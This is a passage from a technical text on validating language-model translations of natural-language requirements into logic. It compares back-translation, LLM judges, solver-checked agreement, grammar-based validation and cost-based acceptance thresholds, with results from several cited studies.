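Comparing the back-translation with the original text avoids this gap, but it can still miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. With P for "the pump runs" and V for "the valve is open", the correct formula for "the pump runs only if the valve is open" is P→V. Suppose a model confuses "only if" with "if" and writes V→P. When the same model translates V→P back into English, it may reproduce the original sentence because it still confuses the two phrases.

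The two English texts are now identical, so the word score is 100, each text entails the other, and every clause has a match. Translating the description into logic gives V→P again, so the formal cycle passes as well. Running the model at temperature zero makes this outcome more likely.

A different model that didn't make the same mistake might translate V→P as "if the valve is open, the pump runs", which would reveal the error. A fixed template, like those in Amazon's policy checker, would always produce that sentence. Templates therefore prevent a second mistake in the back-translation from hiding the first, but a person or program still has to notice that the result differs from the original sentence.

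### Comparing the methods on altered formulas

Judging the formula directly requires no back-translation, so there are fewer steps where errors can occur. Amster and colleagues cite a comparison from Mathesis, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. With DeepSeek-V3 used throughout, the direct judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the round trip.

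In November 2026, Clark and Katz published a broader comparison of methods, along with their own validator, which uses a hand-written grammar of English. They tested each method on the same set of correct and altered first-order formulas, which their purely structural gate had failed to tell apart. A solver had confirmed that each alteration changed the formula's meaning.

Two of the datasets Clark and Katz used, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, contain short, regular sentences, such as "If something is rough and blue then it is warm." The ProofWriter test had 4,297 correct formulas and 21,584 altered ones, and the PrOntoQA test had 9,494 correct and 27,255 altered. They built the third, LongFaithCheck, to be harder. It has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong formulas, each with seven to ten predicates.

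The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Each cell contains the percentage of correct formulas the method accepted, followed by the percentage of wrong formulas it accepted.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF score of at least 75 | 27.7 / 17.3 | 40.7 / 12.7 | 33.3 / 23.8 |
| Two-way entailment | 39.8 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 22.3 | 37.8 / 28.2 |
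| Clausal coverage | 53.0 / 13.7 | 97.7 / 2.4 | 59.1 / 31.6 |
| Formal cycle | 90.3 / 78.0 | 93.1 / 82.7 | 4.9 / 4.0 |
| Direct judge | 80.1 / 2.2 | 94.6 / 1.6 | 98.8 / 50.1 |

On LongFaithCheck, the TF-IDF gate accepted 333 correct formulas and 238 wrong ones, a precision of about 58%, compared with 50% for accepting formulas at random. It also rejected two-thirds of the correct formulas. It did somewhat better on the other datasets, perhaps because some of the changes replaced a name or a predicate and so altered the words.

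The formal cycle behaved much as expected from the earlier argument. On short sentences, Qwen could usually describe and retranslate a formula, correct or not, so about four-fifths of the wrong ones passed. On long sentences, it could rarely do either, so almost everything failed. In both cases, the result depended more on how well Qwen did the two extra translations than on whether the formula was faithful.

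The judge was much better on the short sentences. If half of the formulas in each test had been correct, its precision would have been about 97% on ProofWriter and 98% on PrOntoQA, where clausal coverage did slightly better. On LongFaithCheck, the judge accepted half of the wrong formulas, and its precision fell to 66%. The tests differed in more than length, however. The ProofWriter prompt included worked examples, one of which showed the judge rejecting a formula with reversed arguments, one of the errors it then had to detect.

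Other judges were more lenient. On LongFaithCheck, Phi-3.5-mini accepted 70.7% of the wrong formulas and Mistral-7B accepted 95.0%. A majority vote of the three models accepted 73.2%, so voting was worse than using Qwen alone. Adding judges helps only if each of them can detect errors and they don't all miss the same ones.

The Qwen judge did even worse on the formulas that the three small models had written themselves for LongFaithCheck sentences. It accepted 51.6% of the correct formulas and 61.0% of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. It accepted 1,408 wrong formulas in total, 388 more than a parser alone did, so at least 388 of them must have been malformed.

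The parser also came close to or beat the best method based on a language model on the other datasets, except PrOntoQA. The score is the average of the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. The parser scored 89.2% on ProofWriter, against 86.0% for the best language-model method, and 80.2% against 81.9% on RuleTaker, a similar dataset. On PrOntoQA, it scored 58.0% against 73.4%. Stronger translators would make mainly well-formed errors, which are harder for a judge to detect.

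These percentages do not carry over directly to a system like VeriTrans. The logic was first-order, and some of the changes, such as swapping "all" for "some", have no propositional counterpart. The models were far weaker than those available in late 2026, and Clark and Katz adapted the published methods instead of reproducing them. VeriTrans uses a larger, fine-tuned model and a fixed list of symbols, and Monty gives its model the surrounding code. TF-IDF would still ignore word order, because that follows from how the score is calculated and not from any model's ability.

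Stronger judges still make mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with DeepSeek-R1's Olympics premise. Because a judge's performance varies so much with the model, the prompt and the length of the sentence, a developer should test the judge on the requirements being translated. Clark and Katz's method is easy to copy. The developer makes small changes to formulas that people have already checked, uses a solver to confirm that each change altered the meaning, and counts how many of the changed formulas the judge accepts.

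### Finding and repairing the step that failed

A failed formal cycle shows that at least one translation changed the meaning, but not which one, so Amrollahi and colleagues added a diagnosis. They used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. Either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated each rule into a formula in typed first-order logic, described the formula in English, and translated that description into a second formula. Each step was a separate call with the same fixed vocabulary. The solver Z3 then compared the two formulas.

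If they differed, a model examined the three steps in order and named the first one that had changed the meaning. It explained the mismatch using only the two texts or formulas on either side of that step. The translating model then redid that step with the explanation in its prompt, and redid any later steps. The system allowed three rounds of repair per rule.

The researchers compared this with doing no repair, repairing a step chosen at random, and starting again from the original text. The table shows the percentage of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

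| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Step diagnosed by the same model | Step diagnosed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | same |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | same |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Claude's diagnoses also saved model calls. On the traffic rules, each successful repair took 7.2 calls, compared with 19.9 when starting again. In two further runs on the wildlife rules, repairing the diagnosed step still took fewer calls than starting again but was no more successful on average.

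GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly. It attributed them to the first translation 83% of the time on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, so most of its repairs amounted to starting again with an extra call. This was largely because it was instructed to examine the steps in order. Without that instruction, GPT attributed errors to the first translation in only 9% of traffic cases and 16% of wildlife cases, although Amrollahi and colleagues did not test whether those diagnoses were more accurate. Letting Claude diagnose GPT's translations gave the highest pass rates in the study.

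A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean better formulas. In about three-quarters of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to the back-translation or the second formula. Repairing those steps does not change the first formula, which is the one a solver would use. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore probably came from removing false alarms.

A small human check supports this. One researcher judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing whether they had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four were mostly right but each had one detail wrong. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. For 7 of the 11 failed formulas, the researcher agreed with the system about which step had failed.

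A larger but noisier measure is consistent with the solver's verdicts. After repair, the entailment model labeled the original rule and its back-translation unrelated or contradictory about twice as often when the cycle failed as when it passed, but it still did so for about 16% of the rules that passed.

No repair method worked for 26 of the rules. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and some had numerical limits that depended on another condition. Others combined "and" and "or" in nested conditions, which the two translations structured differently. The back-translation could also restate an exception as a positive rule, which the next step then turned into the opposite of what the law meant. Nested conditions and exceptions can also occur in propositional requirements.

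This design compares the formula with the original text only after the cycle has failed. If the first translation drops a condition and the next two steps are accurate, the formulas agree and the diagnosis never runs. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a dropped condition can pass this way, and suggest adding an entailment check or a model-based check to the loop. A propositional pipeline could have a model judge every formula directly against the original text, including formulas that pass the cycle, and keep the formal cycle for locating the errors the judge finds.

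## Comparing independent formalizations of the same text

Another way to check a translation is to generate several formulas for the same text, using different models or repeated runs of one model, and use a solver to test whether they are equivalent. If two formulas are not equivalent, at least one of them is not what the author meant, so disagreement is a reliable warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the formulas can share a mistake.

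### Turning a disagreement into a question

Suppose three runs translate the plant's requirement as follows:

- (T∧C)→(S∨A)
- (T∧C)→(S or A, but not both)
- (T∨C)→(S∨A)

An equivalence check on the first and third formulas might return the case where T is true and the other atoms are false. In English, the plant is hot, its cooling works, and it neither shuts down nor sounds an alarm. Anyone who reads the requirement can see that it allows this case, which eliminates the third formula.

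The first two formulas are the inclusive and exclusive readings of "or". The text is unclear about whether an overheating plant may both shut down and sound an alarm, so someone who knows what the author meant has to choose between them. The solver's output has the same form in both cases, so a person has to work out which disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the text and which from a mistranslation.

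Hall and Eiers applied this method to their 64 dialysis requirements, with five translations of each. For 12 requirements, the translations were not all equivalent. After the text was reworded using the solver's distinguishing cases, all five translations of every requirement agreed. The new wording is evidently clear to the model, but the original author still has to confirm that it matches the intended meaning.

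### Why a vote can pick the wrong formula

One simple way to choose among candidate formulas is to group the equivalent ones and keep the largest group. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) show how this fails on an Amazon cloud rule that requires logging for every method in a web interface's configuration. Let M mean that the configuration contains at least one method, and L that every method in it has logging enabled. Of ten formulas from a language model, four were equivalent to M→L and three to M∧L. These differ only when the configuration has no methods, which M→L permits and M∧L forbids. Amazon's cloud treats that case as a violation, so choosing the largest group gives a formula that lets violations through.

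Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidates by strength, using a solver to determine which candidates entail which. A language model then judges, one step at a time, whether moving from a stronger candidate to a weaker one would admit a case that the text forbids. This search ends at the weakest candidates that still guarantee the requirement. A second search starts from the weak end and finds the strongest candidates that the requirement guarantees. A formula called the ambiguity residue describes the cases that the second result allows but the first excludes. In the logging example, the residue is ¬M. For the plant, the "but not both" formula entails the inclusive one, and the residue is T∧C∧S∧A, the case that a person has to decide.

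They tested the method on 64 rules, using a logic with quantifiers and data types. For 44 rules all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed conforming and violating configurations to find out what each rule really permits:

| How the formula was chosen | Matched the expert's | Safe but possibly too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 |
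| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ordering by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The ordering seems to matter. When the same model judged each candidate separately against the text, it chose an overly weak formula for 5 rules and rejected every candidate for 6.

Acar and Goldweber prove that their selection is never too weak if the language model never wrongly approves a step. That condition can fail, and in a larger test on 152 rules they confirmed three selections that were too weak. They inspected by hand only the selections that a model had flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the steps and did the flagging, so a single misreading could survive all three stages. No selection method can help with the 44 rules on which all the candidates agreed, because any error there is in every candidate.

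### How Amazon's Answer Verifier measures agreement

Amazon's policy checker requires its translations to agree instead of taking a vote. An and colleagues describe its Answer Verifier, in which language models translate each chatbot answer three times into claims, each with a premise and a conclusion. For example, "The plant is hot with its cooling offline, so an alarm will sound" has the premise T∧C and the conclusion A.

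Each claim then gets a confidence score. For a premise p and a conclusion q,

confidence = (number of translations that entail p→q but do not entail ¬p) / (number of translations).

The second condition excludes vacuous support. A garbled translation might contain ¬(T∧C), meaning that the plant is never hot while its cooling is offline. This formula entails (T∧C)→A, but it also entails (T∧C)→¬A, so it is not evidence for either.

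The score depends on entailment, which is weaker than equivalence. Suppose two translations are (T∧C)→A and the third is T→A. All three entail (T∧C)→A, so that claim gets full confidence even though the translations are not all equivalent. Only the third entails T→A, so that claim gets a confidence of one third.

By default, a claim needs full confidence before the solver compares it with the policy. The system has seven possible verdicts. The examples below use the plant's two rules, (T∧C)→(S∨A) and S→A, as the policy:

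| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A very long answer |
| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | "The plant is hot and its cooling is at half power, so an alarm will sound" |
| No translations | The policy has no atoms for the content | "The operator may go home" |
| Impossible | The rules contradict the premise | "The plant shut down without an alarm, so it was hot" |
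| Invalid | The rules and premise contradict the conclusion | "The plant is hot with its cooling offline, so no alarm will sound" |
| Valid | The rules and premise entail the conclusion | "The plant is hot with its cooling offline, so an alarm will sound" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "The plant is hot with its cooling offline, so it will shut down" |

The order matters for "impossible" because such a premise would otherwise make every conclusion both valid and invalid. When a translation is ambiguous, the system returns two of the competing versions and an assignment on which they differ, giving the user the kind of question described earlier.

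The solver helps most when a text is easy to translate but hard to reason about. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough to admit a senior to a park in the low season. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged this answer correct, but the solver returned "satisfiable" because the visitor can get in by first buying $15 of park credit for $9.

An and colleagues describe this cross-check only for answers, not for the policy's rules. Even when three translations of an answer agree, the solver can therefore still compare them with a mistranslated rule. A team that generates a specification would need to translate the rules more than once as well.

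### What full agreement gained and cost

An and colleagues tested the verifier on 563 answers (377 correct, 186 incorrect) to questions about 59 documents. Most of the incorrect answers were made by mechanically altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion, so they may not resemble a chatbot's real mistakes. Nobody had vetted the policies. Three runs gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on incorrect ones. The table compares the verifier with language models acting as judges and with the 2023 systems LINC and Logic-LM.

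| Method | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | No verdict because of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 1 |
| Verifier, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 9 |
| Verifier, all three agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 5 |
| Three judgments, all agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | – |
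| One judge with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | – |
| LINC | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 210 (18.6%) | 33 | 98.0% | 13.6% | 1,149 |

"Soundness" here does not have its usual meaning in logic. An and colleagues define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

When it required full agreement, the verifier wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. Soundness is hard to interpret without recall, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. It also depends on the share of incorrect answers in the test. A third were incorrect here, so a checker that approved everything would score 67%, but the same checker would score 99% for a chatbot that was wrong once in a hundred answers.

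An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, and report recall alongside it. They chose it because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. If an answer isn't approved, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to an employee. This reasoning suits a chatbot better than a specification. People who rely on a specification work only with the accepted formulas, so the share of those that are wrong matters more to them.

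AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) uses "accuracy" loosely when it advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, the version requiring full agreement detected 14.9% of the correct responses and classified 42.4% of all responses correctly.

Requiring full agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Much of the drop in wrong approvals comes from approving less overall. If the single-translation version had discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 wrong ones would have remained. With counts this small, the difference between 14 and 10 could be chance. Some of the 10 may come from errors in the unvetted policies, which agreement about the answers cannot remove.

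A plain judge, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the verifier, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals was wrong. The verifier is better only for users who need very few wrong approvals and can tolerate losing most of the right ones. LINC's approvals look the most reliable, with one wrong in 76, but it gave no verdict in 41% of decisions. Logic-LM gave none in 68%, and its approvals were still the least reliable in the table.

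### Bringing in facts from outside the text

Some systems use context to narrow down the candidates. Monty, the tool for Java assertions in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, uses the program's behaviour. It generates five assertions, discards those that do not compile or whose clauses match the English poorly, and then runs the program on automatically generated inputs to see which assertions hold.

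Monty's "decision matrix" keeps the best-matching assertion that holds and also the best-matching one that fails, because the developer may be looking for a bug. If both exist, a test generator finds an input on which they differ, and the developer says whether the intended assertion is true for that input. In the list-insertion example, the two assertions differed only when the inserted element was null.

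On the main set of 416 tasks, GPT-oss's first attempt was right 85.3% of the time, and Monty's final choices were right 92.8% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 91.6%, mainly because Monty returned nothing for many tasks the model got wrong. The questions contributed little to these gains because they came up in only nine tasks for each model. A program that already had the correct assertion answered them in place of a developer.

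Monty has less room to improve on the results of stronger models. On a subset of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got 87 right on its first attempt, and Monty raised the total to 88. Monty did worst on 66 descriptions of assertions that were deliberately false of the program. On these, GPT-oss's final choices were right 61.3% of the time and Qwen's 22.7%. The paper suggests that models tend to choose assertions that look valid, which resembles the silent correction of faulty mathematics.

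*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers logic problems from the US law school admission test. A model first drafts 20 plans in English, each listing the variables and explaining how to formalize each sentence, and then writes a program in first-order logic for each plan. A solver runs the programs. Since each question has exactly one right option, the system discards any program that leads to no option or to several, then takes a majority vote among the remaining answers.

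With GPT-4, discarding those programs raised accuracy on the 230 questions from 45.1% to 78.4%. Voting alone helped much less. When the researchers imitated LINC's voting with GPT-4o, accuracy stayed between 38% and 45% no matter how many translations they sampled. In their analysis of GPT-4, the full system still got 51 questions wrong. For 35 of these, no correct candidate was left to vote for, and for the other 16, a correct candidate remained but lost the vote.

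The vote counts only answers, so two programs with different errors can add to the same option's total. A requirement also doesn't come with a list of options guaranteed to contain exactly one right answer. Engineers could still use the idea by testing candidate formulas on cases they already know should be allowed or forbidden. If a candidate formula forbids the plant's normal operation, they can discard it before comparing the others.

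### Using a hand-written grammar as the second translator

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's validator for first-order logic, derives its comparison formulas using the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand. A parser finds up to 20 grammatical analyses of a sentence. Another program works out the possible scopes of words like "every" and "not", considering up to 120 readings, and fixed rules convert each reading into a formula. The solver Z3 then compares the language model's formula with each of these formulas.

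FOL-Proof accepts a formula that is equivalent to any reading of the sentence. For "Every student saw a teacher", it accepts both the formula in which all the students saw the same teacher and the one in which they may have seen different teachers. Propositional sentences can be ambiguous too. "The plant shuts down or sounds an alarm and logs the event" can mean S∨(A∧L) or (S∨A)∧L, where S stands for shutting down, A for sounding an alarm and L for logging the event. A validator of this kind should accept either formula.

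FOL-Proof rejects a well-formed formula only after checking it against every reading that its conversion rules cover and finding no match. It abstains if the sentence has too many readings, if the rules cover none of them, or if Z3 runs out of time. A rejection is not quite conclusive, because the formula could match a reading that the rules do not cover.

In tests with the altered formulas that defeated the round-trip checks and the judges, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one. On formulas written by language models, its verdicts matched the reference at least 99.7% of the time on each of four datasets. The disagreements were 11 abstentions and 52 formulas that FOL-Proof accepted but the reference rejected (10 in LongFaithCheck, the set of long sentences, and 42 in PrOntoQA).

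Clark and Katz examined these 52 cases. Five involved sentences like "Some nurse checked every pump", where FOL-Proof accepted a formula that allows a different nurse for each pump, a legitimate reading that the reference had left out. Another five involved sentences like "Some pump is not running", where it accepted a formula meaning that no pump is running. The grammar permits this reading, but people rarely mean it. The other 42 cases, from PrOntoQA, have a similar cause. A gate that accepts every grammatical reading will therefore let through some formulas that a competent reader would reject.

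This reliability comes with limited coverage. When Clark and Katz ran FOL-Proof on the correct ProofWriter formulas, it accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. The altered ProofWriter formulas were made from 4,297 "certified" correct ones, so the perfect score on them probably applies only to sentences that the program can process. Abstentions also add up when a problem contains several sentences. In a reasoning test that required every premise and the question to pass, all the system's answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA questions and 70.2% of RuleTaker questions. Mistranslations by the small models account for some of the unanswered questions.

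FOL-Proof also works only on restricted English, and each new subject area needs a profile that sets its conventions. RuleTaker, for example, treats "the cat" as the name of one individual, while PrOntoQA treats "cat" as a class. Clark and Katz wrote the profiles with help from a language model and tested them partly on cases from the benchmarks, so the published accuracy may be higher than a new project would get. Long sentences can have thousands of parses, which makes exhaustive search impractical for much real text.

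### How independent the models are

Shared errors were a problem in software engineering long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system compares their outputs. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 24 versions had failures, and they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. One cause is ambiguity in the specification, which can mislead every team in the same way, just as an ambiguous requirement can mislead every translator that works from it.

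A small calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two translators each get 10% of requirements wrong, and a gate accepts a formula only if their translations are equivalent. Let j be the share of requirements that both get wrong, and s the chance that two wrong formulas for the same requirement are equivalent. If each requirement has one right reading, both translators are right on a share 1 − 0.2 + j of the requirements, so

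share of accepted formulas that are wrong = js / (0.8 + j + js).

| Situation | j | s | Accepted formulas that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translators fail independently | 1% | 25% | 0.3% |
| They fail on the same requirements | 10% | 25% | 2.7% |
| They fail on the same requirements, usually in the same way | 10% | 87% | 8.8% |

In the last case, the second translation achieves almost nothing, because one translator alone would be wrong 10% of the time.

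Dai and colleagues measured the 25% figure on first-order specifications of programming tasks. When the same small model wrote two wrong formulas for a task, they were equivalent 25.2% of the time on an easier benchmark and 10.1% on a harder one. On one task, the most common wrong formula appeared 8 times in 30 attempts and the correct one only 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong formula. The figure could be higher for propositional logic, because there are fewer ways to mistranslate a short requirement, and a model that confuses "only if" with "if" will nearly always write the same reversed implication.

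*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this kind of agreement because they offer only a few wrong options.

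Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In one of its datasets, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it consistently across repeated runs. This small sample suggests that checking a model's consistency would not reveal these shared errors.

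These tests did not involve translation into logic, but many of the wrong formulas for Newcomb and Ochoa's manual-override requirement left out the same prohibition, which suggests that the problem occurs in such translation too.

Dai and colleagues tried to make a model's errors less alike by changing the notation. Their program collects ten sample formulas for a task, cuts them into fragments, and builds two new notations from the pieces. A solver chooses the cuts so that both notations can express every sample, but with differently shaped syntax trees. The model then writes ten formulas in each notation, and the system accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one in the other notation.

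This reduced the rate at which wrong formulas matched from 25.2% to 21.9% on the easier benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder one. Accepted formulas were also correct more often than under voting. With the best of the three model settings, 68.8% of accepted formulas passed all the tests on the easier benchmark, compared with 62.7% under voting. The other 31.2% were wrong, incomplete or too hard for the solver to confirm. However, the method accepted a formula for only 29.8% of the tasks, compared with 73.3% for voting.

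Comparing the two notations also revealed an ambiguity that was mostly not visible from repeated sampling. One task is to check whether a word or any rotation of it occurs inside another word, and the text doesn't mention empty words. For an empty word, 8 of 10 formulas in the first notation gave one answer and all 10 in the second gave the other, so the second set alone would have made the text seem clear.

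Models' translations differ much more often on real documents than on short instructions. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 to translate texts into temporal logic, each at two temperature settings, giving four formulas per text. All four were identical for 84.7% of short robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 23.1% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words.

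NEUROSTAR then tries to resolve the differences by finding sequences of events on which the formulas disagree, asking a language model which ones the text allows, and giving each translator the answers along with all the competing formulas. After several rounds, the formulas for 107 of the 108 sections of the law had converged. For each of 106 converged formulas, human reviewers examined one sequence that the formula forbids, and they agreed in 89 cases that it broke the law. In the other 17, the translators may well have converged on a formula that forbids something legal.

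The translators had seen one another's formulas by that stage, so their agreement was no longer independent evidence. A team that wants to use agreement as evidence of faithfulness should record it in the first round, before the translators exchange anything.

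## Setting the acceptance threshold and handling what is rejected

An acceptance gate is a fixed rule for deciding whether a formula enters the specification, based on evidence such as similarity scores, judges' verdicts and agreement between translations. VeriTrans accepts formulas that score at least 75, and Amazon's Answer Verifier requires all three of its translations to agree. A stricter rule lets in fewer bad translations but rejects more good ones, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The team also needs a plan for the rejected formulas, because the specification is incomplete without them.

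### Four outcomes

A formula is either faithful or unfaithful, and the gate either accepts or rejects it. The letters below stand for the number of formulas with each outcome:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | a (correct accept) | b (false reject) |
| Unfaithful | c (false accept) | d (correct reject) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

precision = a / (a + c)

recall = a / (a + b)

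coverage = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

Raising the threshold can only remove formulas from the accepted group, so coverage and recall fall or stay the same. Precision rises only if the removed formulas are wrong more often than the ones that remain.

Precision also depends on the translator. Let g be the share of all formulas that are faithful, r the recall, and f the share of unfaithful formulas that the gate accepts. Then

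precision = g×r / (g×r + (1−g)×f).

Clark and Katz tested a gate modelled on VeriTrans's, with the same threshold of 75. They used 3,000 translations of long sentences into first-order logic, all produced by small models, and only 23.1% of these were right. When Qwen wrote the back-translations, the gate accepted 26.7% of the right formulas and 10.4% of the wrong ones, so its precision was about 44%. If 84% of the translations had been right, the same acceptance rates would have given a precision of 93%. A team therefore can't assume that a published precision will hold for a different translator or for harder text.

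### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular formula is faithful, given its score. Let c_FA be the cost of a false accept and c_FR the cost of a false reject. Accepting the formula has an expected cost of (1−p)×c_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p×c_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR).

If a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject, the cut-off is 20/21, or about 95%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 99%.

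This version assigns no loss to rejecting a wrong formula, but a reviewer has to spend time on every rejected formula, right or wrong. If each review adds a loss of k, accepting has the lower expected loss when (1−p)×c_FA < k, so the cut-off becomes 1 − k/c_FA. This is a form of Chow's rule, a standard result that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for classifiers that may decline to answer. When c_FA is 20 times k, the cut-off is 95%, so the two versions hardly differ when the loss from a false accept is relatively large.

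Sometimes reviewers' time limits how many formulas a gate can reject. A team that can review only a third of its formulas has to accept the other two-thirds. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best policy is still a cut-off on risk, so the gate should accept the formulas with the lowest probability of error until it has accepted two-thirds of them.

Using a single value for c_FA is a simplification, because a lost safety rule is usually harder to notice than an invented restriction. A team that can estimate whether a formula is more likely to be too strong or too weak could use a separate threshold for each case.

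### Applying the rule to VeriTrans

To use the cost rule, a developer has to measure how often formulas with a given similarity score are right, because a score of 80 does not mean the formula has an 80% chance of being faithful. Liu and colleagues report such figures for the 2,100 SATBench puzzles. The last column below is p/(1−p), the cost ratio at which accepting and rejecting a formula from that group have the same expected cost.

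| Similarity score | Formulas | Reported as equivalent to the reference | Accept if a false accept costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% | 58 false rejects |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% | 22 false rejects |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% | 6 false rejects |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% | 1.2 false rejects |

At 20 to 1, the rule accepts the top two groups, so the threshold is 80. At 30 to 1, it accepts only the top group. Taking the reported rates at face value, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

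| Threshold | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Rejected formulas that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% | 100% | – |
| 70 | 74% | 95% | 83% | 54% |
| 80 | 61% | 97% | 70% | 64% |
| 90 | 38% | 98% | 44% | 76% |

A threshold of 70 meets the 95% cut-off only on average over all the accepted formulas. Of the 277 formulas scoring between 70 and 80, 236 (85%) are right and 41 are wrong. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would accept them all. If a false accept counts 20 times as much as a false reject, the 41 errors count as much as 820 false rejects, far more than the 236 that the change avoids.

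At 20 to 1, the total loss, measured in false rejects, is about 1,221 with a threshold of 80 and 1,257 with a threshold of 90, compared with 1,771 if every formula is rejected. Even the best threshold therefore reduces the loss by only about 31%.

Most of the formulas that the gate rejects at a threshold of 80 are correct (about 535 of 829). Liu and colleagues call these cases "intentional false negatives" and accept them in exchange for high precision. In Amrollahi and colleagues' small human check of Texas laws, 8 of the 11 rejected formulas examined were also faithful. A rejection from gates like these is weak evidence that a formula is wrong, so the formula needs to be checked again.

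### Two measures that disagree

Liu and colleagues also report how often the accepted formulas lead the solver to the right label, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The gate does not improve this accuracy. At a threshold of 75, it accepts 1,422 formulas, of which 94.2% give the right label, compared with 94.46% of all 2,100. By subtraction, about 95% of the rejected formulas also give the right label. Label accuracy stays near 94% at every threshold they tried from 60 to 95, and they conclude that the gate "primarily controls how much data we keep".

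The disagreement arises partly because the label test misses many lost conditions, which could explain why low-scoring formulas have such good labels. The errors it does catch are mostly lost or weakened conditions. These barely lower the similarity score, so they may be about as common among high-scoring formulas as among low-scoring ones.

However, this explanation fails for formulas scoring 90 or more, where the reported equivalence rate is 98.3% but label accuracy is only about 94%. A formula that is logically equivalent to the reference is satisfiable exactly when the reference is, so it must give the right label. Label accuracy in any group of formulas should therefore be at least as high as the equivalence rate.

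The paper's "CNF equivalence" therefore can't be logical equivalence to the reference on the same set of outputs. Liu and colleagues don't define the term or include it in their list of four evaluation metrics. The figures may come from a different run, or from some other comparison of the clauses. The table of thresholds still illustrates well how to apply the cost rule, but it is weak evidence that VeriTrans's gate reaches 97% precision. A team that wants to use a similarity gate should have people write reference formulas for a sample of its own requirements, then test equivalence with a solver.

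### Specifications with several requirements

A specification is right only if all its formulas are right. If a specification has n requirements and the outcomes are independent, all n formulas pass the gate with probability coverageⁿ, and a specification that passes is fully right with probability precisionⁿ. With VeriTrans's reported figures at a threshold of 80, this gives:

| Requirements | Specifications that pass whole | Of those, fully right |
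|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 97% |
| 5 | 8% | 87% |
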